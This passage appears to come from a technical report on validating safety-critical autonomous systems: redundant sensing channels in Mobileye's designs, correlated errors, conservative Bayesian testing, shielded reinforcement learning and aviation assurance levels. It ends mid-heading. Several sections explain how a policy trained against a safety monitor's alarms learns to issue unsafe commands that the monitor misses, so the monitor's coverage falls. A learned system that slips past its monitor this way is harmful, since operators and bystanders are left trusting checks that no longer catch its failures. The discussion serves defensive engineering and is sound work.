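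The strength of a test also depends on what counts as an example. A camera taking 30 images a second produces 10⁵ of them in under an hour, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so they are not independent trials. The paper's introduction describes the dataset as about 10⁵ hours of driving, about as much as 330 people drive in a year, which is a far stronger test.

A larger test solves the problem if engineers know c:

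| c | Largest permissible p | Error-free examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁵ |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁵ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁶ |
| 1,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.3 × 10⁶ |

The number of examples needed grows only with the square root of c. Even if joint errors were a thousand times as common as independence predicts, 7.3 million examples would be enough, compared with three billion for testing the whole system. The method therefore tolerates dependence between the channels' errors better than the figure of 1.7 suggests.

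However, the table treats c as constant while the subsystems improve. Suppose 5% of each subsystem's errors have a cause that also defeats a second subsystem. This is the beta-factor assumption, and it makes c equal to 0.05/p, or 5,000 when p is 10⁻⁵. c therefore rises as the subsystems improve and p falls. The bound is then 6 × 0.05 × p, so p must be below 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ and the test needs 900 million examples. Testing the subsystems separately would save only 70% of the work.

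The second assumption is more accurate if most errors left after development occur in situations that are hard for every subsystem.

### Why c is hard to measure

Engineers can estimate p from each subsystem's own errors, but c depends on how often two subsystems err together. With p at 10⁻⁵ and c at 1.7, a subsystem can be wrong in at most 1.7 of every 100,000 cases where another is wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to see one subsystem make about 180,000 errors while the other answers correctly every time. One subsystem would take 1.8 × 10¹⁰ examples to make that many errors, six times as many as a direct test of the whole system would require.

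The truck has the same problem. Its budget requires the monitor to let through no more than 6% of the policy's unsafe commands. Showing this requires the monitor to stop 49 unsafe commands in a row. At the permissible λ of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, the trucks would need 5.9 × 10⁷ hours to produce that many, about the same as the 6 × 10⁷ hours needed to test the rate of unstopped commands directly. The two figures are close because both tests have to rule out the same number of joint failures.

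The engineers could get the 49 commands sooner from an early version of the policy. If it made mistakes a hundred times as often, 590,000 hours would be enough, and a simulator could shorten this further. But many of the early version's mistakes would be easy ones that later training removes, and the monitor would probably do better on those. A result of 49 out of 49 would therefore rule out a badly matched monitor but would not establish the 6% for the final policy.

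Other experiments give some idea of how large c can be. The students' anti-missile programs failed together about ten times as often as independence predicted, and a c of 10 at a p of 10⁻⁵ would put Mobileye's bound at six times its target. For the pairs of neural object detectors, c was between two and four. But two detectors can't err together more often than one of them errs, and these were wrong on roughly a fifth of objects, which limits c to about 5, whereas at a p of 10⁻⁵ it could be as high as 100,000.

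### Reasons to expect a low c

Mobileye bases its case for a low c on the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can misread irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, because particles in the air reflect its light. The formula counts these two errors separately, so they would not count as coinciding. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a lidar reporting dangers everywhere would make the car drive slowly, and a needless emergency stop at low speed is not very dangerous.

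This is a good argument about weather, but weather is only one possible shared cause. The argument does not cover errors in training labels that several subsystems share, or a parked car that hides a child from every sensor. The three proposed subsystems also overlap. According to the paper, the car can use its cameras to find its position on the map, so a blinded camera could disable two of the three votes. A map also shows lanes and kerbs but not pedestrians, so only two subsystems can detect a person.

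When two subsystems disagree there is no majority, so designers have to choose which error to reduce. If the car brakes when either subsystem reports a danger, it misses a danger with probability at most cp², but brakes needlessly with probability up to 2p. The truck can tolerate this, but at a p of 10⁻⁵, a car would brake needlessly up to 20,000 times as often as Mobileye's target allows.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who specialises in automated vehicle safety, praised the proposal as a rigorous first attempt in an interview with EE Times, but expected some of its assumptions to fail in the real world. *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, a 2018 Ars Technica article, quotes his doubts about independence in particular: "Someone will have to demonstrate they are true in practice, not just assume them." He also thought it almost certain that the proposal contained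 false assumptions its writers had not noticed.

Koopman's first objection is stronger than it may appear, because the usual way to demonstrate independence is the test that Mobileye wanted to avoid. The objection applies less to the formula, which allows for dependence through c, but the paper gives no evidence for any particular value of c.

The software that combines the subsystems can fail too. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, told Ars Technica that this software needs a lot of code, which creates more opportunities for bugs. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the logic for voting and handing over control has its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect. In a fault tree, a failure of the voting software is a cut set with one event, so its rate alone would have to be below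 10⁻⁹ per hour. Developers might be able to prove that a simple vote on three yes-or-no answers is correct, but deciding whether a camera and a radar have detected the same cyclist is much more complicated.

### Multiplying hours by hours

A later version of the argument uses only two channels. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written at Mobileye's parent company Intel, Weast (2020) aims for one dangerous sensing failure in 10⁷ hours. Weast calculates that a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel would fail together once in 10⁸ hours if they were independent and each failed once in 10⁴ hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate each channel's rate in a few months. The rule of three supports that estimate, since it requires 30,000 hours per channel, or 300 hours per car.

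Weast counts only the failures that would make the car break its safety rules. Missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road doesn't count, and neither does losing sight of a car in one image out of 60. This definition suits a risk target, but it makes the count depend on how the planner would have reacted.

The multiplication hides a further assumption, because 10⁴ hours times 10⁴ hours gives square hours. Two channels are dangerous together only if one fails while the other is still failing. If their failure rates are λ₁ and λ₂ and their failures last d₁ and d₂ hours, independent failures overlap at a rate of:

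λ₁λ₂(d₁ + d₂)

If each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, failures that last a second overlap about 6 × 10⁻¹² times an hour. Failures that last an hour overlap 2 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is close to Weast's result. Failures that last ten hours, such as mud covering a camera and a radar fault, overlap 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or once in five million hours. At that rate the car misses its goal even though the channels are independent. Each channel therefore needs a way to detect its own lasting faults, as the truck's scanner does by checking a mark on the chassis.

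### Mobileye's designs since 2017

Mobileye applied this argument in its test vehicles. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two completely separate self-driving systems, with one development car driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar alone. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the production vehicle combines the two, with the cameras as its main system. Mobileye reports that the commercial version has 11 cameras, 6 radars and 9 lidars. The company expects to need tens of thousands of hours of data to validate each channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensor data early.

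Driving two cars, each with only one set of sensors, is strong evidence that each channel can manage without the other, and it gives a direct estimate of each channel's p. It cannot give a value for c, because the two cars never face the same situation at the same moment. Driving one car with both channels can, provided that something else establishes what was on the road when the channels agreed. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe one possible source, which is to label recordings automatically after the drive, when later images show what was hidden earlier. Labels from the same kinds of sensors could still repeat some of the channels' errors.

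Mobileye's safety page describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. The 2017 paper used a more careful formula, which multiplied that product by c.

A majority vote works only for yes-or-no decisions. Three systems may give three different answers about where a lane runs, leaving none with a majority. Mobileye instead uses a primary system that proposes an answer, a guardian that checks whether it is valid, and a fallback that supplies another answer if the guardian rejects the first. Mobileye explains that for a simple decision, such as whether to brake, this gives the same result as a two-out-of-three vote.

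The design can fail in three ways. The guardian can accept a wrong answer from the primary system, reject a right answer when the fallback is wrong, or correctly reject a wrong answer when the fallback is wrong too. Each way requires two of the three parts to fail, so if each part fails with probability at most p, the design fails with probability at most 3cp². Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state the result for independent failures, where c is 1. The truck's policy, monitor and brakes correspond to the primary system, guardian and fallback.

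Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also give a reason for training the channels separately. They construct an artificial problem with three signals, each wrong with a small probability ε, and make one much harder to learn than the others. Three networks trained separately and combined by majority vote reach an error proportional to ε². A single network trained on all three signals stays at an error of about ε for a very long time because it learns to rely on the easy signals. The signals' errors are independent by construction, so the example supports separate training but provides no evidence about c on real roads.

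Mobileye's 2024 paper *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Molnar, Granot, Shany and Shashua, sets two requirements, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) summarise in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*. The system must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do. It must also avoid unreasonable risks, and the company must state openly which risks it considers unreasonable. aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* notes that the second requirement also involves following established safety standards.

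A human-level target would make separate testing much easier to justify than the 2017 target does. Suppose the car may make one dangerous sensing error per million hours, the human rate of fatal accidents in the 2017 paper. Testing each subsystem for 30,000 hours without an error would show a p of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the bound of 6cp² would meet the target for any c up to about 17. However, Mobileye still says on its *True Redundancy* page that self-driving cars must be several orders of magnitude safer than human drivers.

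The design has changed little since then. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, a report from the 2025 CES trade show, describes the primary, guardian and fallback as a way to ensure that a failure involves at least two subsystems. It adds that the simplest alternative, braking whenever any one of three sensors signals the need, would triple the rate of needless braking. A 2025 article by Mobileye on building AI from several specialised components still refers to the 2024 safety architecture. The company also plans to run its own robotaxi service, and TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* describes independent sensing systems that work in parallel and continuously check one another. Years of logs from such a service could provide the evidence about joint errors that the original argument lacked.

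### Adding evidence from before the test

The rule of three doesn't account for anything engineers knew before the test. If a truck with a mathematically verified monitor and a truck with no monitor complete the same test without failures, the rule gives both the same upper bound on their failure rate. Bayesian inference can combine earlier evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify one, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details they had to invent.

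Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a form of conservative Bayesian inference in which the assessor states only a goal ε that the developers tried to reach and a probability θ that they reached it, rather than a full prior distribution. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least confidence after the test.

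For a test without failures, the worst case is simple. With probability θ the true failure rate is exactly ε, and otherwise it is just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at θ/(1 − θ), and n miles or hours without a failure multiply them by about e^((p − ε)n). To reach 95% confidence, the odds have to rise to 19 to 1, which takes:

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

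Zhao and colleagues apply the conservative method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Using the ordinary statistical method, a RAND Corporation study found that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, the conservative method requires only 69 million miles. If that prior confidence is 10%, it requires 476 million.

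To justify 90% confidence in so ambitious a goal before road testing, Zhao and colleagues would rely on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. It would use no machine learning, and engineers could verify it by conventional methods. Driving the complete vehicle would then supply the rest of the confidence. This avoids having to estimate c, because the test counts the failures of the whole system, including joint ones. The prior confidence still has to allow for dangers that neither channel detects.

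For the truck, the limit on unstopped unsafe commands is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If prior evidence made the engineers 90% confident that the true rate was at most a tenth of that limit, they would need 1.7 × 10⁷ hours without a collision from this cause instead of 6 × 10⁷. The fleet would take just over three years instead of twelve. If their confidence were below about 56%, the conservative method would take longer than the rule of three.

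With this method, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim below ε, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates. The method also requires a great deal of driving once failures occur. Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 fatal accidents takes about 5 billion miles with the ordinary method and 79 billion with the conservative one, even with a prior confidence of 90%.

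The method also gives a 95% confidence bound, while the truck's risk target limits an average rate. Zhao and colleagues show that the most pessimistic prior distribution for one of these measures can be too optimistic for the other, so an assessor has to choose the measure first and then find the most pessimistic prior for it.

### After retraining

The method can also carry some evidence over to a new version of the system. The assessor states a probability φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. The new version then needs no further testing if φ is 1, about 19 million miles if φ is 0.99, and about 170 million miles if φ is 0.8.

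The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed, because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. A longer record for the old version helps at first but eventually hurts, because it becomes stronger evidence that the old version was exceptionally safe, and in the worst case the new version does not share whatever made it so.

For the truck, a φ of 0.99 would require another 4.8 million hours of testing after the first 17 million, or nearly a year of work for the whole fleet. If the developers retrained the policy every three months, each version would be replaced before its test was finished.

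## Training a policy to meet its share

Testing can only reject a policy that exceeds its share of the risk target, so developers have to train the policy to meet it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they would subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe command and guess how large the penalty should be. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them set a limit on unsafe commands directly.

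### Reward, cost and a limit

The developers define a reward for useful work and a separate cost for harm. For the truck, the reward could be 1 for each pallet it delivers, and the cost 1 for each unsafe command. If R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over one training episode, and C(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit. If an episode is a six-minute simulated trip, the truck's permissible λ of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour gives d = 8.3 × 10⁻⁸.

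A common method is to maximise R(π) − w[C(π) − d], where w is an adjustable weight. The training program raises w while the cost C(π) is above the limit d and lowers it, but never below zero, while the cost is below the limit. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that such methods encourage safety without guaranteeing it, and that a policy may have to break a constraint to learn it. A popular method of this kind did not converge when they tried it on a simulated drone.

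The truck's limit is also too strict to measure in training. A policy that just meets it issues one unsafe command in 12 million episodes, so a batch of 10,000 episodes would almost certainly contain none, even if the policy exceeded the limit tenfold. The developers therefore have to make dangerous situations more common in the simulator. If people crouch in the truck's path at 1 in 10 aisle ends instead of 2 in 100,000, this danger arises 5,000 times as often. The limit for it can then rise to about 4 × 10⁻⁴, or one unsafe command in 2,400 episodes. Other dangers need their own adjustments.

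### Counting commands or collisions

The cost could instead count only collisions that happen with the monitor switched on. This would measure the actual harm, but not how much the policy relies on the monitor.

If the simulated scanner never gets dusty and the simulated monitor misses only one unsafe command in 10,000, a policy could issue 5 × 10⁻⁴ unsafe commands per hour and still meet the budget of 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. On the real truck, where 6% of unsafe commands get through, the same policy would cause 3 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, 300 times the risk target.

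Training would even favour a policy that drives past blind aisle ends at full speed. This saves time on every trip, and if the monitor brakes whenever someone appears, the policy loses only a few seconds. Suppose this produces one unsafe command an hour. Even a monitor that recognised all of them would break down at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 40 times the budget for unstopped commands, and an injury would soon follow each breakdown.

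The cost should therefore count every unsafe command the policy issues, including those the monitor catches. This also gives the policy more to learn from, because at the permissible λ it issues about 17 unsafe commands for each one that gets through.

### Training with a shield

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a monitor that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two kinds: one gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other overwrites the policy's choice if it is unsafe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a program calculates the risk of every action in a small game world and forbids those above a threshold, which keeps the player a minimum distance from pools of lava. Control engineers often use the term safety filter for a shield that replaces an unsafe action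 with the nearest safe one.

A shield makes training safer and often faster. In simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a drone trained without a shield broke its constraints in 67–83% of training steps, while one trained with a shield did so in about 0.2%. The fastest-learning shielded version reached 80% of its final score in a seventh of the time the fastest-learning unshielded version took. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations over five training runs with one of its shields. The paper also proves that a sufficiently permissive shield does not lower final performance.

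However, a shield can prevent the policy from learning what is dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe what they call action aliasing, in which a shield converts several unsafe actions into the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward. If the truck's monitor stops the truck whenever the policy commands it to drive at a person, a command to do so at 2 metres per second earns as much as one at 1 metre per second, and the reward does not favour the slower command. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that a correction reveals an unsafe action before any violation occurs, and that its size indicates how unsafe the action was.

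### Removing the shield

Several experiments removed the shield after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the policy plays two-player Snake, and the shield blocks moves that risk a collision. In *CBF-RL* (2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues used a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a drone that follows a figure of eight and scores up to 250 points for accuracy.

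| Task | Training | Result with shield | Result without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, wins in 1,000 games | No shield | 913 | 870 |
| | Shield | 906 | 698 |
| | Shield and penalty | 919 | 776 |
| Navigation, successful runs | No shield | not tested | 51.4% |
| | Shield | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| | Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Drone, points | No shield | 200 | 222 |
| | Shield and weak penalty | 213 | 11 |
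| | Shield and strong penalty | 211 | 211 |

The training method makes little difference in any of the three tasks when the shield is on. Testing only the complete system would therefore not show how much a policy depends on its shield.

The effect of the penalty varies by task. In the navigation task, a policy trained with the penalty but no shield succeeded in 91.9% of runs, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In Snake, policies trained with a penalty still did worse without the shield than the policy that never had a shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this is because the penalty applies to moves that might lead to a collision later, which makes the connection harder to learn. The unshielded Snake policy also had a strong incentive to learn from its collisions because it lost 100 points for each lost game, compared with only 1 point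 for each collision in the navigation task.

The drone's score measures only accuracy. Without the shield, all the policies broke their constraints, including the one that still scored 211. A strong penalty therefore reduced the policy's dependence on the shield but did not make the policy safe without it.

A policy trained with a shield does not always come to depend on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), policies that began training with a shield continued to perform well after the researchers switched it off, especially if they phased it out. The shield had helped these policies find rewards they would rarely have reached by chance.

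For the truck, the results without a shield indicate λ, since they reveal what the policy does when nothing corrects it.

### Shields on physical robots

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both a shield and a penalty, then ran it without the shield. The robot walked around obstacles even when its operators commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps, where a policy trained without these methods stumbled. They see this training as a way to avoid running a shield on a robot with limited computing power and noisy sensors. In the navigation experiments, however, 7.3% of runs failed without the shield and 1% failed with it, so those results do not support removing the shield from a truck with a strict risk target.

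In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) tested how well policies work with the shield on. They took two existing policies that make a humanoid robot copy a given movement, TWIST2 and SONIC, and continued training them in five ways. They then measured how much of the time the simulated robot was touching an obstacle or inside its safety margin.

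| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| Shield | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| Shield and penalties | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| Shield and information about the nearest constraint | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| Shield, penalties and information | 1.7% | 11.3% |

In tests on a real robot reaching past a basketball with the shield on, the TWIST2 policy trained without a shield was too close to the ball 47% of the time. The policy kept pushing forward while the shield pushed back, and in five of ten trials the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to stop it. After training with all three additions, the policy was too close only 8% of the time and no trial needed an emergency stop. SONIC improved less, from 7.6% to 5.2%, and its average position error rose from 5 to 12 centimetres.

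These results are a good reason to include the monitor's interventions in training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same shield in training and deployment, so that policies learn to avoid needless interventions. The truck would benefit less, because its monitor only stops it and doesn't alter its steering. But a policy trained without these stops might drive at the same person again as soon as the monitor releases the brakes.

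The largest improvement for TWIST2 came from giving the policy the same information about the nearest constraint that the shield uses. But an error in that information would then affect both the policy and the shield, so a similar arrangement on the truck would raise β.

### When the monitor's alarm is the cost

Training can only remove mistakes that it penalises. If it counted unsafe commands by counting the monitor's alarms, which is the simplest method, it would remove the mistakes the monitor detects but leave those it misses.

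Suppose a policy issues 100 unsafe commands in a fixed set of simulated trips and the monitor detects 99 of them. Training then removes 90 of those 99. The policy now issues 10 unsafe commands, 9 of which the monitor detects, so the monitor's coverage has fallen from 99% to 90%. One unsafe command still gets through, as before. The table continues the example.

| Recognisable commands removed | Unsafe commands left | Coverage | Commands that get through |
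|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 98% | 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 98 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Engineers who kept using the old coverage after training would greatly overestimate the benefit of training. Leaving common causes aside, the truck's permissible λ at a coverage of 0.99 was 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. A policy that started at this limit would now have a λ of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. With the old coverage, the engineers would calculate 5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour, but the true rate would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, only 8% lower than before training. The permissible λ has also fallen, to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, so the policy has almost no margin. If the engineers raised the truck's speed because of the apparent improvement, they could easily exceed the budget.

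Training on alarms can also increase the risk. Suppose the scanner detects less when the truck drives close to the racks. A policy penalised for every alarm might learn to stay there, because it would trigger fewer alarms without slowing down. If 9 recognisable unsafe commands and 3 unrecognisable ones remained, λ would have fallen by 88%, but the number of unsafe commands that got through would have tripled.

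*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about much more general AI systems, recognises this problem. It recommends that monitoring ideally be independent of training techniques, because a monitor's main purpose is to catch the failures that training did not remove. However, it expects the monitor's loss of usefulness to be minor in practice, and smaller than the safety benefit of the training. That may be true of overall safety, but the truck's engineers also have to state a value for k, and in the example above the old value would be badly wrong even though the truck had become slightly safer.

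### A car that learned and a monitor that did not

Coverage can fall even if developers never use the monitor in training. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions at successive stages. A conventional monitor with its own lidar, unchanged throughout, applied the brakes if it calculated that a collision was close.

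Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every trip exactly and let the monitor brake only in the two seconds before the crash. In this way they could count how many of each version's own crashes the monitor prevented. These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
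|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between the first and second versions, training removed about half of the crashes the monitor could prevent and about half of those it could not. Between the second and fifth, it removed 57% of the preventable crashes and none of the others. Over that second period, the car became 42% safer without its monitor but slightly more dangerous with it.

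With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. An engineer who used the second version's coverage for the fifth would have underestimated the fifth's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all four traffic levels.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that such reversals can happen and make no claim about how common they are. The evidence comes from a single training run, and even the best version crashed about once every three kilometres without the monitor, so the figures are a poor guide to a mature product. In their experiment, coverage probably fell because the network learned to handle the easier situations first, and the ones that remained were also hard for the monitor. The researchers left open whether using the monitor's alarms in training would make this loss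 worse. The worked example above suggests that it would, by adding a second cause.

### A separate cost signal

For these reasons, the developers should calculate the cost without using the truck's own monitor. This is fairly easy in a simulator, which has the position of every person, including those no sensor can detect. After each command, the simulator can run a copy of the scene forward for a few seconds with the monitor switched off. If the truck hits someone fast enough to injure them, the command was unsafe and the policy incurs the cost, whether or not the monitor would have detected the danger.

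If training with this signal removed 90% of all unsafe commands, recognisable or not, the number that got through would fall from 1 to 0.1 and coverage would stay at 99%. The simulated car results suggest that this is too optimistic, since situations that are hard for the monitor may also be hard for the policy to learn. But the signal would at least train the policy to improve in those situations.

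The monitor could still be active in some training episodes, so that the policy learns how to continue after a stop. But its alarms should not affect the training objective or which policy the developers keep. Choosing the policy with the fewest alarms out of 20 has a similar effect to penalising alarms, because it favours a policy whose mistakes the monitor misses.

Alarms from real warehouses still give the truck's developers useful information. If they find in the log that the policy often drives at people crouching beside pallets, they can add many such scenes to the simulator, including some in which the scanner cannot see the person. They then use the alarms to help find a cause and the simulator to determine the policy's penalty.

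A separate signal can't correct errors in the simulator, such as a floor with more grip than the real one. On real trucks, developers could check the signal with warehouse ceiling cameras that neither the policy nor the monitor uses.

### Measuring again after every retraining

Engineers have to measure both λ and k again after each retraining. Terrosi and colleagues call it an illusory solution to test the monitor once and then combine its coverage with the failure rate of each new controller. They call for assessing the controller and monitor together at every change, and acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing them separately.

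The cost recorded during training can't replace this measurement. Training selects policies that do well in the training scenes, so their cost is likely to be lower there than in new scenes. The engineers need scenes that weren't used in training. They can run the new policy through them without the monitor to estimate λ, then replay each unsafe command with the monitor on to estimate k, as Terrosi and colleagues did.

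As the policy improves, the monitor's coverage takes longer to measure because the policy issues fewer unsafe commands. Showing a coverage of at least 0.9 with 95% confidence requires the monitor to catch 29 unsafe commands in a row. With a λ of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ and a simulator that makes dangers 5,000 times as common, the policy takes about 13,000 simulated hours to produce 29 unsafe commands. Before the retraining, when λ was ten times as high, it would have taken about 1,300 hours.

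A monitor that is itself a neural network may need to be retrained as well as measured again. In experiments with real robots, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* reports that after the robots switched to a different task, monitors that had stopped learning scored 0.49–0.58 at telling failures from successes, where guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that kept learning did no better in the first ten runs after a switch but reached 0.71 by runs 21–30. Switching tasks differs from retraining a policy, but both change which failures occur. The truck's monitor could not adapt this way in use, because it would have to learn from collisions.

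Engineers who cannot yet measure k might assume that retraining leaves the rate of unstopped commands unchanged, and so take no credit for the fall in λ. This would have been nearly right for the simulated car in light traffic, where the crash rate with the monitor rose by only 4% between the second and fifth versions. With twice as many vehicles, that crash rate rose by 18%, so the assumption would have been too optimistic.

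## What safety standards allow

Even if engineers can show that the truck's policy stays within its share of the risk target, most safety standards give them no way to use that figure. A typical standard sets numerical limits only for random hardware failures. For systematic faults, it sets a level of rigour that determines how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test the design.

### Rates for hardware, rigour for software

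Safety standards regulate how people develop a new program because the failure rates required of dangerous machines are usually too low to measure before the program enters service.

Civil aviation uses development assurance levels from A to E, with A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The software guideline DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. At level C, tests have to run every statement in the program. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

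None of this produces a failure rate. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that a probability calculation usually counts only the hardware that runs a program and the reliability of the program's inputs. A fault tree drawn this way would represent the truck's policy only as a computer that might break down, and would leave out λ.

IEC 61508 assigns safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4 to both hardware and software. For a device that works on demand, SIL 2 means that random hardware failures stop it from working on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands. For the device's software, SIL 2 means a set of recommended development techniques, so the rating does not measure how often the software fails.

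A trained policy's errors are systematic, so standards address them through rigorous development, but the usual methods work poorly on a neural network. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting aviation's machine-learning standard, points out that engineers can trace ordinary source code back to a requirement. They can't do this with a network, because training produces its detailed design. Coverage tests also reveal little, because the program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a single camera image can run nearly every statement whether or not the network recognises crouching people.

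The best evidence about a policy is statistical, and the committee has not fully decided how to treat it. On one slide, it describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. A policy with a λ of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ is wrong in some situations, so the two statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the policy meets its threshold.

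### Aviation: a strong monitor and a weaker function

ARP4754 is SAE's guideline for developing civil aircraft systems. It lets designers lower the level of one part if the hazard arises only when another, independent part fails too. Revision A, from 2010, permits these combinations for two parts:

| Level the hazard requires | Unequal split | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and C | B and B |
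| B | B and D | C and C |

No part can drop by more than two levels, however many backups stand behind it.

Designers have to show two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the channels work from different requirements, so that one misunderstood requirement cannot make both fail. Development independence means that different people build the channels by different means, such as different programming languages. Designers argue for both kinds qualitatively, without estimating a β, so channels that barely pass the analysis get the same reduction as channels that share almost nothing.

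### What happens when the function is learned

Fenn and colleagues examine whether these splits still work when the complex function is learned. If the function is conventional, designers can assign level A to a simple monitor and level C to the function. ARP4754A also describes a backup design with a level A primary channel and a level C backup. Fenn and colleagues would reverse this for a learned primary channel and give the conventional backup the higher level.

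They then turn to runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from the learned function to a trusted controller. ASTM International published a standard practice for it in 2021. Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that the method works in aviation, and cite a system that automatically prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. If the monitor, switch and trusted controller have to reach level A, however, current assurance processes impose three conditions on a learned function:

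- Its developers must assure it to at least level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect all of its failure conditions, under all operating conditions.
- None of its failures may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think separation could meet the last condition, but find it unclear whether anyone can meet the other two. The condition on detection is especially hard for the truck because it amounts to a coverage of 1. In the credit formula, a monitor with a coverage of 0.99 lets λ grow 91-fold if there are no common causes, but it would not qualify under the aviation rule, which gives no partial credit. A monitor that treats all hidden floor as occupied would come closer, but it could still miss someone lying below its beam.

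Designers can also take the reduction only once. If the truck's engineers lower the policy's level because the monitor backs it up, they cannot then split the policy into two networks that check each other and lower the level again for each.

The reduction also depends on where engineers draw the boundary of the learned function. Developers often clean up sensor data before passing it to a network. Fenn and colleagues argue that if the monitor receives the same cleaned data, the cleaning software needs the monitor's level of assurance. For the truck, if both channels use the filter that removes dust from the scanner's readings, developers have to build the filter as rigorously as the monitor.

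Some designs that appear to include a backup get no reduction in the required level. Fenn and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks issue most of the advice and a conventional lookup table takes over wherever the networks are known to perform poorly. Only one channel handles any given situation, so the networks have no backup when they are in use and need the full level. The designers chose networks because they use much less memory and power than a table for every situation. The truck's policy would also need the full level if a conventional program drove the truck past aisle ends and the policy drove it everywhere else without a monitor.

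Fenn and colleagues also reject a method from research on self-driving cars, in which a vehicle accepts more uncertain estimates when the situation seems less risky. Aviation's fail-safe design principles require margins for conditions that nobody foresaw, and this method would reduce those margins to improve performance.

### Road vehicles: splitting an integrity level

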